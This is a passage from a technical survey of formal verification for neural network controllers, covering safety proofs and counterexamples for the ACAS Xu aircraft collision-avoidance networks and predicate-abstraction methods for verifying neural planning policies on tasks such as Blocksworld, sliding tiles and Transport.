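- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- v_own and v_int, their speeds.

The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score and repeats the calculation every second.

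### One property in numbers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended an SMT solver to ReLU networks and tested it on ten properties of these 45. Nearly every property pairs a box of inputs with a condition on the scores. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship:

| Input | Box for property 3 | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
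| θ | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −π to π |
| ψ | at least 3.10 rad | −π to π |
| v_own | at least 980 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | at least 960 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score anywhere in the box. The network therefore has to output a turn instruction, but any turn is acceptable. The box makes up about one forty-millionth of the input space.

Katz and colleagues, whose team included two developers of the networks, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, chose the boxes themselves. From maps of the best advisory for each position of the intruder, they formulated the expectations that the networks should not advise unnecessary turns, alert inconsistently within a region, or issue strong alerts while plenty of time remains. They state the limits of each box without deriving them from a requirement on the aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network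 Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a derivation is difficult. Aviation standards require engineers to break a system's requirements down into a complete specification for each component, but the specification for a network is usually just a set of examples.

Property 3 shows how far a plausible input box can be from the purpose of the system. It tests whether the network recognises a head-on threat, but only when the advisory can no longer make a difference. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder keeps its course, one will occur whatever the network advises.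 If τ, the time until they lose vertical separation, is 5 seconds or more, they will pass each other well before then.

### What the proofs cost

The ten properties gave 171 queries, since some applied to many networks. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. The running times that Katz and colleagues list add up to about ten days. Property 3 took just under 8 hours for 42 networks, while property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for certain distant intruders, took 50 hours for one network. The solver used floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs were not guaranteed to be sound.

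The current competition uses the same ten properties and input boxes but checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Ladner and colleagues limit each tool to six hours for the whole set, compared with the ten days that Reluplex took.

### Why the ten proofs do not keep aircraft apart

Two years after Reluplex, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, called such properties "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found encounters in which the 45 networks steer the ownship into a near mid-air collision.

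In one of them, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path and would be safe if it kept flying straight. After seven seconds the system orders a weak right turn. It keeps ordering right turns for the rest of the encounter, and 54 seconds later the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

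A network could satisfy all ten properties and still cause this collision, because none of them applies at any moment of the encounter. Properties 1 to 4 require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second. Property 5 covers only intruders slower than 400 feet per second, and property 6 only aircraft with almost opposite headings. The other four concern networks for aircraft that still have vertical separation.

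Checking more boxes would help only if someone knew which advisories are dangerous, which depends on the advisories that follow. Proofs about single decisions can together establish safety over a whole encounter if the condition they check comes from an inductive invariant. Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, using a simplified game in which an intruder tries to hit an aircraft that can only climb or descend. They call a state critical if the aircraft can still avoid the intruder, but only by choosing a suitable action now. A network that chooses such an action in every critical state avoids every collision.

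The researchers divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 were critical. The solver proved the condition for only 21,400 of these, and over 90 percent of the rest contained a real counterexample. In random sampling, only 9.9 percent of scenarios entered a critical cube, so ordinary testing would rarely reach the states where the network fails. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the same principle to networks that give vertical advisories. It takes a set of safe actions from an existing proof about the aircraft's motion and checks whether the network stays within it. A successful check proves safety with no time limit.

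### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran checked the closed loop directly for collisions, so they did not need a condition on single advisories. They divided positions, speeds and headings into cells and changed the controller to round its inputs, so that every state in a cell gets the advisory the network computes for one representative point. A single run of the network therefore determines the advisory for the whole cell, and the method needs no bounds on the network's output.

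The search begins with the collisions, which take up a small part of the state space:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into cells, and pick one cell and the advisory that was in force.
2. Compute exactly which states lead into it one second later under that advisory.
3. Run the network on each cell that overlaps these earlier states, once for each possible previous advisory. Keep the cells for which it gives the advisory in question.
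4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, this collision is unreachable. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

The analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the ownship keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and that the sensors are perfect. These assumptions favour the system, so they weaken any proof, since real intruders turn and pilots hesitate. But they make a counterexample more serious, because a collision avoidance system should at least work in ideal conditions. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft meet head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so the analysis can miss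 a collision that happens between two checks.

Bak and Tran began with cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This gave 1,267,200 starting cases, and the search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. When they replayed such paths with the original controller, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the cell sizes for position and speed. The search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe again. They had to refine the cells further to find a collision that also happens without rounding, at an ownship speed of 964.1 feet per second.

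Random simulation would have had trouble finding collisions at high ownship speeds. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

The cells have a different role here from the blocks on the track. The original network may give several advisories within one cell, while the rounded one gives only one, so the rounded system is not an over-approximation of the original. Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement eventually produces either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original one. They point out that a proof for the rounded system does not show that the original is safe. An engineer could close this gap by installing the rounding on the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the controller in use, but that controller would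 again behave like a large lookup table.

### Closed-loop proofs that succeeded

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had reached a positive result using cells that do form an over-approximation, so a proof carries over to the original controller. They used a verifier to find every advisory the network might give in each cell, and assumed that any of these could occur at any point in the cell. They then worked forwards from the edge of sensor range.

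The researchers studied HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early ACAS Xu, and made several choices to suit the analysis. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft and trained the networks on x and y coordinates because distances and angles had led to loose bounds. They also made the cells smaller near the ownship, where precision matters most. Using 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours, they proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

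In all the studies below, the intruder flies straight.

| Study | Controller | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 200 | 185 | safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | prototype, equal altitude | 700 | 600 | safe from 90.3% of start states |
| Bak and Tran | prototype with rounding | 200 | 185 | safe |
| Bak and Tran | prototype with rounding | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | safe |
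| Bak and Tran | prototype | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | collisions |

In the third row, which uses Julian and Kochenderfer's speeds, Bak and Tran's method also finds no collisions, and it needs only 61 seconds. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, and the range of speeds explains much of the difference. Collisions are easier to avoid when the ownship is slightly faster, because an intruder that is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the ownship can chase it into a collision.

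Clavière and colleagues checked every instant instead of one per second. They assumed that the ownship first detects the intruder at 8,000 feet, and divided the start states into 198,764 cells. When the proof for a cell failed, they split it, up to twice. The computation took about 12 days. Intruders approaching from the left or right were the hardest cases, and the proofs covered only about 75 percent of their start states.

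Positive results can depend on small tolerances. The HorizontalCAS proof requires exact turn rates and fails if they can vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks, which then alerted more often and tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second. They also tested VerticalCAS, a sister system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The proof failed when pilots could take three seconds to react, because the networks kept reversing their advice. Adding a rule outside the network to block a second reversal restored the proof.

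Verification can avoid assuming that the intruder flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game and prove that the ownship has a winning strategy against an intruder that makes its own decisions. However, the proof is about strategies, so it would apply to a network only if the network followed a winning one.

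### Network, property or cells

Some failures clearly came from the networks. When vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", Property 8 requires the network to repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network does neither and disagrees with the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed on 92 to 99 percent of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of those where it gives a turn, which are the states where advisories matter most. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since a strong left turn in place of a weak one also counts.

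Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver correctly found that 35 of 36 networks violated it, but Katz and colleagues then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The failures therefore came from an unnecessary requirement rather than from faulty networks.

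The coarse cells explain the first collisions between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, which disappeared without rounding. They may also explain why Clavière and colleagues have no proof for 9.7 percent of start states, but some of these states could lead to real collisions, and their forward analysis can't show which.

The collisions that Bak and Tran confirmed without rounding are real within their model, so the cells did not cause them. Parts of the system other than the networks may have, though. In one encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 feet, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest changing the design by extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. In another encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as θ jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", so the likely cause is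 the way the inputs encode direction.

It is less certain why the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran ran the encounter only with the networks, and the original table might give the same advice. The table balances the probability of a collision against a penalty for alerts, so its advice can leave a small risk that a closed-loop proof would not allow.

This matters for newer designs that aim to reproduce the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues store it as binary decision diagrams, which save memory by sharing repeated parts of the decision logic. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, keep a network and add a small table of the grid points where the network is wrong. In their tests on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the result matches the original table at every grid point, though not necessarily between grid points. Both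 designs remove the errors introduced by compression, but they would also reproduce any collision the table itself allows.

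## Planning policies checked with hand-written predicates

Bak and Tran could divide their encounters into cells because two aircraft can be described by only a few positions, speeds and headings. In AI planning tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, a state combines many whole-number variables, so a full grid would have too many cells. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) instead grouped the states using hand-written predicates and measured how the proofs depended on them.

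### Keeping only the steps the policy takes

A planning task in this setting has state variables, each with a bounded range of whole numbers, and operators that change them. An operator consists of a guard g (the condition for applying it), an action label l and an update u that gives the next state. Several operators can share a label, so one action can have several outcomes. For example, an attempt to move a block may succeed or fail. The policy π assigns one label π(s) to each state s.

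The full state space contains every transition that some operator allows. The policy-restricted state space keeps a transition from s with label l only if π(s) = l. Policy predicate abstraction (PPA) is the predicate abstraction of this smaller graph. Block A has a transition to block B through an operator exactly when some state s meets four conditions:

- s lies in A;
- s satisfies the guard g;
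- the update u takes s into B;
- π(s) = l.

Ordinary predicate abstraction omits the last condition, so it covers every possible policy at once. On the track, the operators would be "right" and "stay". A policy that always chooses "right" would reach 9, so no set of predicates can prove the track safe for every policy. Once the controller is fixed, the single predicate "x ≥ 8" is enough. The only state in {0,…,7} from which "right" leads to 8 is 7, and the controller chooses "stay" there. The abstraction therefore has no transition from x < 8 to x ≥ 8, and the proof succeeds.

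Vinzent and colleagues build only the blocks reachable from the start blocks. Their program continues after it reaches an unsafe block, because it may still prove other start states safe.

### Asking the network about a whole block

The first three conditions are constraints on whole numbers, which a general SMT solver such as Z3 can usually handle quickly. The fourth involves the network, so the solver needs a constraint for every neuron, and two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons can give up to 2¹²⁸ cases. The solver also repeats the check many times, since m predicates allow up to 2ᵐ candidate successors for each block and operator.

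The program therefore tries cheaper steps first:

1. It rules out candidates by simple implications. If the next state must satisfy "x ≥ 8", it also satisfies "x ≥ 5".
2. It tests the first three conditions without the network. If no state meets them, there is no transition.
3. It tests all four conditions with the variables relaxed from whole numbers to real numbers. This allows it to use Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks that Marzari and colleagues list as an extension of Reluplex. Every whole-number solution is also a real solution, so if Marabou finds none, there is no transition.
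4. If Marabou returns a fractional solution, the program branches. For x = 3.5 it asks again with x ≤ 3 and with x ≥ 4, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or every branch fails.

A small network shows why the last step can matter. Suppose "stay" always scores 0 and "right" scores

0.3 − ReLU(x − 3.5) − ReLU(3.5 − x),

which equals 0.3 − |x − 3.5|. "Right" wins only between 3.2 and 3.8, where there is no whole number. The relaxed test finds a solution at 3.5, but both branches fail, so the policy never moves right.

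Vinzent and colleagues compared five versions of the program, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes per run. The version that used Z3 alone finished for only a few predicate sets. Adding Marabou as a filter helped, and so did passing Marabou's bounds on the neurons to Z3, which reduced the number of ReLU cases Z3 had to check. Using Marabou with branch-and-bound for every question about the network helped much more.

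A fifth version skips the exact test and accepts every transition that the relaxed test allows. It remains sound because it can only add transitions, but it was only slightly faster than branch-and-bound. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) found in an earlier workshop paper with the same title that this shortcut rarely added any blocks on a racing task.

### Four tasks and one scheme for the predicates

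The researchers adapted four tasks from the planning literature:

- In Racetrack, a policy accelerates a car on a small map and must not hit a wall. There are 1,000 random start states.
- In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges six or eight blocks and must never have all of them on the table at once.
- In the sliding-tiles task, a puzzle with eight tiles, one randomly chosen tile must never occupy one randomly chosen position.
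- In Transport, a truck takes 15 packages across a bridge and must not cross with more than one on board.

Moves in Blocksworld and sliding tiles can fail. Each failure raises a cost counter for the block or tile in question. Racetrack has no random failures, because if every acceleration could fail, a crash would always be possible. (A yes-or-no safety property can't distinguish a likely crash from an unlikely one, and Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, later computed bounds on the probability instead.)

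For each task, the researchers used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to train networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some of the Blocksworld and sliding-tiles networks receive the cost counters as inputs and others do not. Including the costs is more natural, but sometimes made verification infeasible.

Every predicate has the form "v ≥ c", where v is a single variable and c a constant. The first predicate for a variable cuts its range in half, and later ones keep halving the pieces until every value has its own block. The cuts do not depend on where the network changes its action. On the track, this scheme could start with "x ≥ 5" and reach "x ≥ 8" in the second round, which is enough for a proof. A proof that needed "x ≥ 7" would have taken at least one more round.

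The order in which the researchers refined the variables differed between tasks. In Racetrack, they refined all variables together. In Transport, they started with the truck's location. In Blocksworld and sliding tiles, they left the cost counters until last because they considered them "least important to safety".

### Too few predicates and too many

A coarse abstraction can be slow despite having few blocks, because each solver query covers a large region of inputs, over which many neurons can be either positive or negative. In Transport, this made small predicate sets extremely slow. With more predicates, the regions shrink and the network behaves more uniformly within each. In the limit, every block contains one state, and a single run of the network answers the query.

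But more predicates also mean more possible blocks. For example, adding two thresholds for each of six cost counters multiplies the number of possible blocks by 3⁶ = 729. Fixing the policy limits this growth, because a policy visits only part of the state space and finer predicates fit that part more closely. For large predicate sets, PPA was faster than ordinary predicate abstraction, even though it also had to query the network. Vinzent and colleagues point out that this speed depends on their networks being small.

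In Blocksworld, the program proved all start states safe once it had every predicate except those about costs. The predicates it had by then made up 40 percent of the full set in one case and 56 percent in another, and the abstraction was easiest to compute with them. In sliding tiles, again with every predicate except those about costs, the program proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe, many of which it had already proved safe with fewer predicates.

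In Racetrack, the program proved nothing until it had all the predicates. By then each block contained a single state, so there was no abstraction left. This is probably because a crash depends on the exact combination of position and speed, so none of the variables can be represented coarsely.

### Running every case, or looking a few steps ahead

Vinzent and colleagues also programmed two alternatives. One of them, explicit enumeration, runs the policy from every start state and follows every possible outcome. It verified each Racetrack policy in less than a second, so abstraction had no advantage there. Enumeration ran out of memory on all the other tasks.

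Bounded model checking uses a solver to check whether the policy can reach an unsafe state within a given number of steps. The query contains a copy of the network for each step, so it soon becomes too large. The table gives results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, in that order. A dash means the search found no unsafe path. The numbers of start states for the last three tasks come from the technical report by Vinzent and colleagues.

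| Task | Start states | Steps checked in 12 hours | Length of shortest unsafe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 1,000 | 12, 11, 7 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks, reads costs | 202 | 6, 5, 4 | –, –, – |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, ignores costs | 4,139 | 5, 5, 4 | –, –, – |
| Sliding tiles, ignores costs | 4,900 | 7, 3, 0 | 2, –, – |
| Sliding tiles, reads costs | 4,900 | 3, 3, 0 | –, –, – |
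| Transport | over 11.7 million | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, – |

The method is useful for finding short unsafe paths, and those it found are real. But checking six steps in Blocksworld doesn't show that the seventh is safe, whereas a PPA proof covers any number of steps. The comparison is somewhat uneven, as Vinzent and colleagues acknowledge, because users supplied predicates only to PPA, and its running times don't include the work of choosing them.

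The method still has trouble with harder tasks. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) ran a later version, which finds its own predicates, on 26 networks with a limit of 24 hours each. This version proved four networks safe and one unsafe. For 18 of the remaining 21, the researchers found unsafe runs by sampling, so no choice of predicates could have proved those 18 safe.

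### Why leaving out the costs worked

The researchers had themselves added the cost counters to the tasks to record failed moves. They knew that a block's cost doesn't affect where it can go and that the unsafe states don't depend on costs. For networks that ignore costs, this justifies leaving the costs out completely.

*If neither the policy, the rules for successful moves nor the definition of "unsafe" refers to costs, then merging all states that differ only in cost creates no spurious path to an unsafe state.*

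Write a state as (z, k), where z is the arrangement of the blocks or tiles and k lists the costs. A failed move leaves z unchanged, so only successful moves matter. If one state with arrangement z can step to a state with a new arrangement z′, then every state with arrangement z can do so, because the policy outputs the same action and the same move is possible. A real run can therefore follow any path through the merged blocks, one arrangement at a time. ∎

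For a network that ignores costs, any start state that still has no proof at this stage is therefore unsafe. A network that reads costs might output different actions for the same arrangement. The merged abstraction then lets the costs change arbitrarily between steps, which can create spurious paths. If the proof still succeeds, the policy is safe whatever costs it reads.

The judgement would have been wrong if "unsafe" had meant that some block's cost exceeds a limit, because the proof would then have needed cost predicates from the start. The researchers could tell which variables mattered because they had written the rules of the task.

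### Other choices made by hand

Vinzent and colleagues also chose the form of the predicates. The method accepts any linear condition, including ones that compare variables, but the experiments used only thresholds on single variables. Suppose a vehicle has a position x from 0 to 10 and a speed v from 0 to 3, and the invariant is x + v ≤ 8. The single predicate "x + v ≥ 9" is enough to describe it. With single-variable thresholds, the proof needs seven predicates: x ≥ 6, 7, 8 and 9, and v ≥ 1, 2 and 3. Predicates that combine position and speed might have helped in Racetrack, but Vinzent and colleagues did not test this.

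Mazouni and colleagues criticise the method for requiring hand-written predicates, which add considerably to the effort. The method also needs access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task, which relies on assumptions. In Racetrack, for example, the model checks for a crash only where the car lands after each move, so a fast car could pass through a thin wall undetected.

The 2022 model also assumes that a run ends when the policy outputs an action that is impossible in the current state, such as sliding a tile off the board. A policy can therefore count as safe because it gets stuck. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) changed the rule so that the policy takes the highest-scoring action that is possible. One sliding-tiles network with 32 neurons per layer was provably safe under the old rule but unsafe under the new one. The Blocksworld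 results that could be compared did not change. Even under the new rule, a policy can be safe without accomplishing anything, for example by moving the same tile back and forth forever.

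## Planning policies checked with predicates found from counterexamples

The Blocksworld and sliding-tiles proofs depended on people who knew that the cost counters could be left until last. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) replaced the hand-written predicates with a CEGAR loop that finds its own. This loop keeps the complete network and splits blocks of states after each failed proof, whereas the loops that merge neurons refine a simplified network.

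### Two causes of a spurious path

A path in a policy predicate abstraction is a sequence of blocks joined by operators. Each transition on the path has a witness, a state in the current block from which the policy takes that step. The witnesses of successive transitions need not belong to the same run, so a path can be spurious.

In some cases, no controller could produce a run that follows the path. The path from {0,…,8} to {9, 10} on the track was spurious for this reason. Its witness is 8, and no start position is one step from 9.

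In other cases the task allows a run along the path, but the network would select a different action at some point. This policy-induced spuriousness does not arise in ordinary predicate abstraction.

For example, a robot has a battery charge x and a task of urgency y, both whole numbers from 0 to 5. It can rest, which changes nothing, or sprint, which empties the battery. A state with x = 0 is unsafe. The network makes the robot sprint whenever x + y ≥ 7 and rest otherwise. Every run starts with x between 1 and 3 and y at most 3, so x + y is at most 6. The robot therefore always rests, and the closed loop is safe.

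With "x ≥ 1" as the only predicate, the abstraction has one block for a charged battery and one for an empty battery. It has a transition from the first to the second because the network sprints in states such as (4, 4). The task also allows the robot to sprint from a start state such as (2, 1), so the path is spurious only because the network rests in every start state.

### From a failed proof to new predicates

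The loop can start without any predicates, so that a single block contains every state. It then repeats these steps:

1. Build the blocks that the policy can reach from the start blocks, and look for a path to an unsafe block. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Ask an SMT solver whether any run from a start state could follow the path if the actions were free. If not, add predicates from weakest preconditions and return to step 1.
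3. If such a run exists, compare its actions with the network's choices. If they agree all the way, the run is a real violation and the policy is unsafe.
4. If the network chooses a different action in some state s on the run, add predicates that separate s from other states in its block, and return to step 1.

The weakest precondition of a condition under an operator describes exactly the states in which the operator applies and leads to that condition. A program computes it by substitution, as in the step from "x ≥ 9" back to "x ≥ 8" on the track, but without using the network.

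*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, by Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, describes a heuristic for the search in step 1 that prefers blocks whose predicate values differ little from those of an unsafe state. The search breaks ties at random, so two runs of the program may find different spurious paths and end up with different predicates.

Step 3 checks only one run, although the network's choices might match another run along the same path. Determining exactly whether such a run exists would require a solver query with a copy of the network for every step, as in bounded model checking. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann showed that the loop doesn't need this query. Splitting a block never removes a real run from the abstraction, so the loop can still find any real violation in a later round.

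### Splitting a block at the witness

For step 4, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann proposed two methods. Witness splitting compares the visited state s, where the network deviates from the path, with the witness w, where it takes the path's action. For every variable v, the program adds

- "v ≥ w(v)" if w(v) is greater than s(v);
- "v ≤ w(v)" if w(v) is less than s(v);
- nothing if the two values are equal.

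In the robot example, suppose the visited state is (2, 1) and the witness is (4, 4). The new predicates are "x ≥ 4" and "y ≥ 4". All start states now lie in the block with x from 1 to 3 and y from 0 to 3. The network never sprints in this block, so the proof succeeds after one split, with three predicates in total.

The solver might just as well have returned (5, 5) as the witness. The loop could then go as follows:

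| Round | Visited state | Witness | New predicates | Largest x + y in any start block afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (5, 5) | x ≥ 5, y ≥ 5 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | x ≥ 4, y ≥ 3 | 7 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (3, 4) | x ≥ 3, y ≥ 4 | 6 |

The proof now takes three splits and seven predicates. The task, the network and the splitting rule are the same in both cases, so the abstraction depends partly on which example state the solver happens to find.

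Concretization exclusion, the other method, uses only the visited state and separates it from the rest of its block. With thresholds on single variables, isolating (2, 1) takes four predicates: x ≥ 2, x ≥ 3, y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2. None of these depends on where the network starts to sprint. The group's later papers use witness splitting.

### Why the loop always ends

*If a task has finitely many states, the loop ends after finitely many rounds with a correct verdict.*

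The verdicts are correct because the abstraction contains every real run and the loop reports a violating run only when the network follows it. The loop is guaranteed to end if every refinement separates two states that shared a block.

Witness splitting separates the states s and w, which lie in the same block. Since the network acts differently in them, they must differ in at least one variable, and the cut for that variable puts them in different blocks.

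With weakest preconditions, the new predicates always split at least one block on the path. Let the path run through blocks A₀, …, Aₙ, and call a state in a block *live* if the remaining operators can take it through the remaining blocks to an unsafe state. The new predicates separate live states from the others, so if they split no block, any block with one live state is entirely live. Aₙ contains an unsafe state, which is live, so all of Aₙ is live. Some state in Aₙ₋₁ steps into Aₙ, so that state is live, and so is the rest of Aₙ₋₁. The same argument applies to each earlier block, so all of A₀ is live, including a start state. A run could then follow the path to an unsafe state, which contradicts the solver's rejection of the path in step 2.

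Every refinement thus adds at least one non-empty block. With N states there can be at most N − 1 refinements, after which every block contains a single state and the abstraction is the original system. ∎

Vinzent and colleagues use the same argument in their 2026 paper on probabilistic safety. The argument guarantees an answer eventually, but the bound has little practical value. The sliding-tiles puzzle, for example, has 362,880 arrangements even without the costs, and a proof that needed a separate block for each would gain nothing from abstraction.

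### Results on 27 policies

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann tested the loop on 27 networks for Blocksworld, sliding tiles and Transport, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes per run. With witness splitting, it proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. When Vinzent and Hoffmann ran the method again for their 2024 paper, with the same limits, they got 13 safe, 6 unsafe and 8 undecided. Three of the later results show how much the cases differ:

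| Policy | Neurons per layer | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks, reads costs | 64 | safe | 10.1 hours |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, reads costs | 16 | unsafe | 82 seconds |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, reads costs | 32 | undecided | over the limit |

A network of the same size as the one in the first row, but without the costs as inputs, took only 14 seconds. The developers' choice of inputs can therefore affect the time far more than the number of blocks in the puzzle does.

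The practical limit in the 2023 experiments was about 80 predicates, but the number of predicates alone does not reliably indicate difficulty. In Vinzent and colleagues' predicate-selection experiments, the standard method averaged only 24 predicates and 9 rounds for the network in the first row, yet many of its runs took hours or timed out. For a sliding-tiles network with 32 neurons per layer that ignores costs, the same method ended with 126 predicates after 72 rounds but took less time on average. When a network reads many variables, each solver query about a large block can take a long time, even if there are few blocks.

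Most rounds in these experiments repaired missing transitions and did not concern the network's choices. The policy-induced rounds still contributed many of the predicates, because a single witness split can add a predicate for every variable. For one network that moves six blocks and takes costs as input, 6 of 20 rounds were policy-induced, and they supplied 30 of the 48 predicates.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann also translated the tasks and networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. It proved none of the policies safe, although it sometimes found an unsafe path faster than their own program. General tools are therefore useful for finding violations in this setting, but using a specialised solver to check one network decision at a time evidently helps with proofs.

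### Cutting only the variables that drive the decision

Witness splitting cuts every variable in which the two states differ, including those that have no influence on the network's choice. Later in 2023, Vinzent and colleagues tried to avoid these unnecessary cuts. They adapted VeriX, which explains a network's output by finding the inputs that matter to it. For an image classifier, for example, it looks for a set of pixels that keeps the answer the same even if the other pixels change slightly.

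In the adapted version, a set of variables is irrelevant if the network's action can't change when those variables move part of the way from the witness towards the visited state and all others keep their witness values. The program goes through the variables from least to most influential, using the solver Marabou to check whether each can join the irrelevant set. A binary search finds the smallest fraction of the distance at which at least one variable is relevant. The program then cuts only the relevant variables.

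In the robot example, the witness is (5, 5) and the visited state is (2, 1). If x and y may each move less than two-thirds of the way to the visited state, x stays at 4 or more and y at 3 or more, so the network still selects sprinting. If they may move two-thirds of the way, they can reach (3, 3), where the network selects resting. Moving x alone reaches only (3, 5), where it still selects sprinting. If the program tests x first, it finds x irrelevant and y relevant, and the only new predicate is "y ≥ 5". If it tests y first, it finds y irrelevant and x relevant, so the result depends on the order of testing as well as on the network.

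The researchers compared seven versions of the program on 18 policies and ran each version with ten random seeds. Some versions placed the cut at the witness, some halfway to the visited state, and one at the fraction found by the binary search. Another chose both the variables and the cuts at random.

Sixteen of the policies were solved by at least one version. A version with explanations was fastest on 7 of them, a version that cut all variables on 5, a simple rule that cut only the most influential variable on 3, and random selection on 1. On 9 of the 16, every version, including the random one, had an average time of the same order of magnitude as the best. Times varied so much between seeds that small differences mean little. Cutting at the witness was somewhat more reliable than cutting elsewhere.

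The explanations made the policy-induced splits smaller but hardly changed the final abstractions. For one Blocksworld network with eight blocks, these splits added 11 predicates on average instead of 27. But the number of rounds rose from 36 to 52, and both versions ended with 62 predicates because the repairs to missing transitions added more. This suggests that the tasks require a certain number of distinctions and that the selection rule mostly affects when the loop finds them. The researchers suspect that their benchmarks are too small to show what a better rule could achieve.

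### Filtering out impossible actions

Under the 2023 loop, a policy could still count as safe because it got stuck. Applicability filtering, a common practice for learned policies, prevents this by restricting the policy to actions that are possible in the current state. Vinzent and Hoffmann extended the verification method to such policies in 2024. The filter is easy to run but makes the solver's queries harder to solve.

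Without the filter, the network chooses action l if l scores higher than every other action l′. With the filter, each comparison succeeds if either l scores higher than l′ or l′ is impossible. Action l′ is impossible if the guards of all its operators fail, and a guard fails if any one of its conditions fails.

Marabou requires such statements to be written as lists of alternatives. If l′ has k operators with m conditions each, a single list must include every way of picking one failed condition per operator, which gives mᵏ combinations, or 243 for 5 operators with 3 conditions each. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead wrote a separate statement for each operator: either l scores higher than l′, or this operator's guard fails. In the example, this gives five statements with four alternatives each, which together mean the same as the single list. The program also drops any operator that cannot apply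 anywhere in the current block.

These and two other improvements reduced the time for the smallest Blocksworld network from 8,550 seconds to 17. A direct implementation of the filter settled only 7 of the 27 policies, while the improved version settled 18. The networks were the same as before, trained without the filter.

| Rule for impossible actions | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
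| The run ends | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| The policy takes the best possible action | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Five policies lost their safety proof under the new rule. Four are Blocksworld networks for which the program ran out of time or memory, and the fifth is the sliding-tiles network that had been safe only because it could get stuck. Three other sliding-tiles networks went from undecided to unsafe, and Vinzent and Hoffmann suspect that these had also been avoiding unsafe states by getting stuck. Refining the abstraction under the old rule could not have revealed this problem, because the rule was part of the model.

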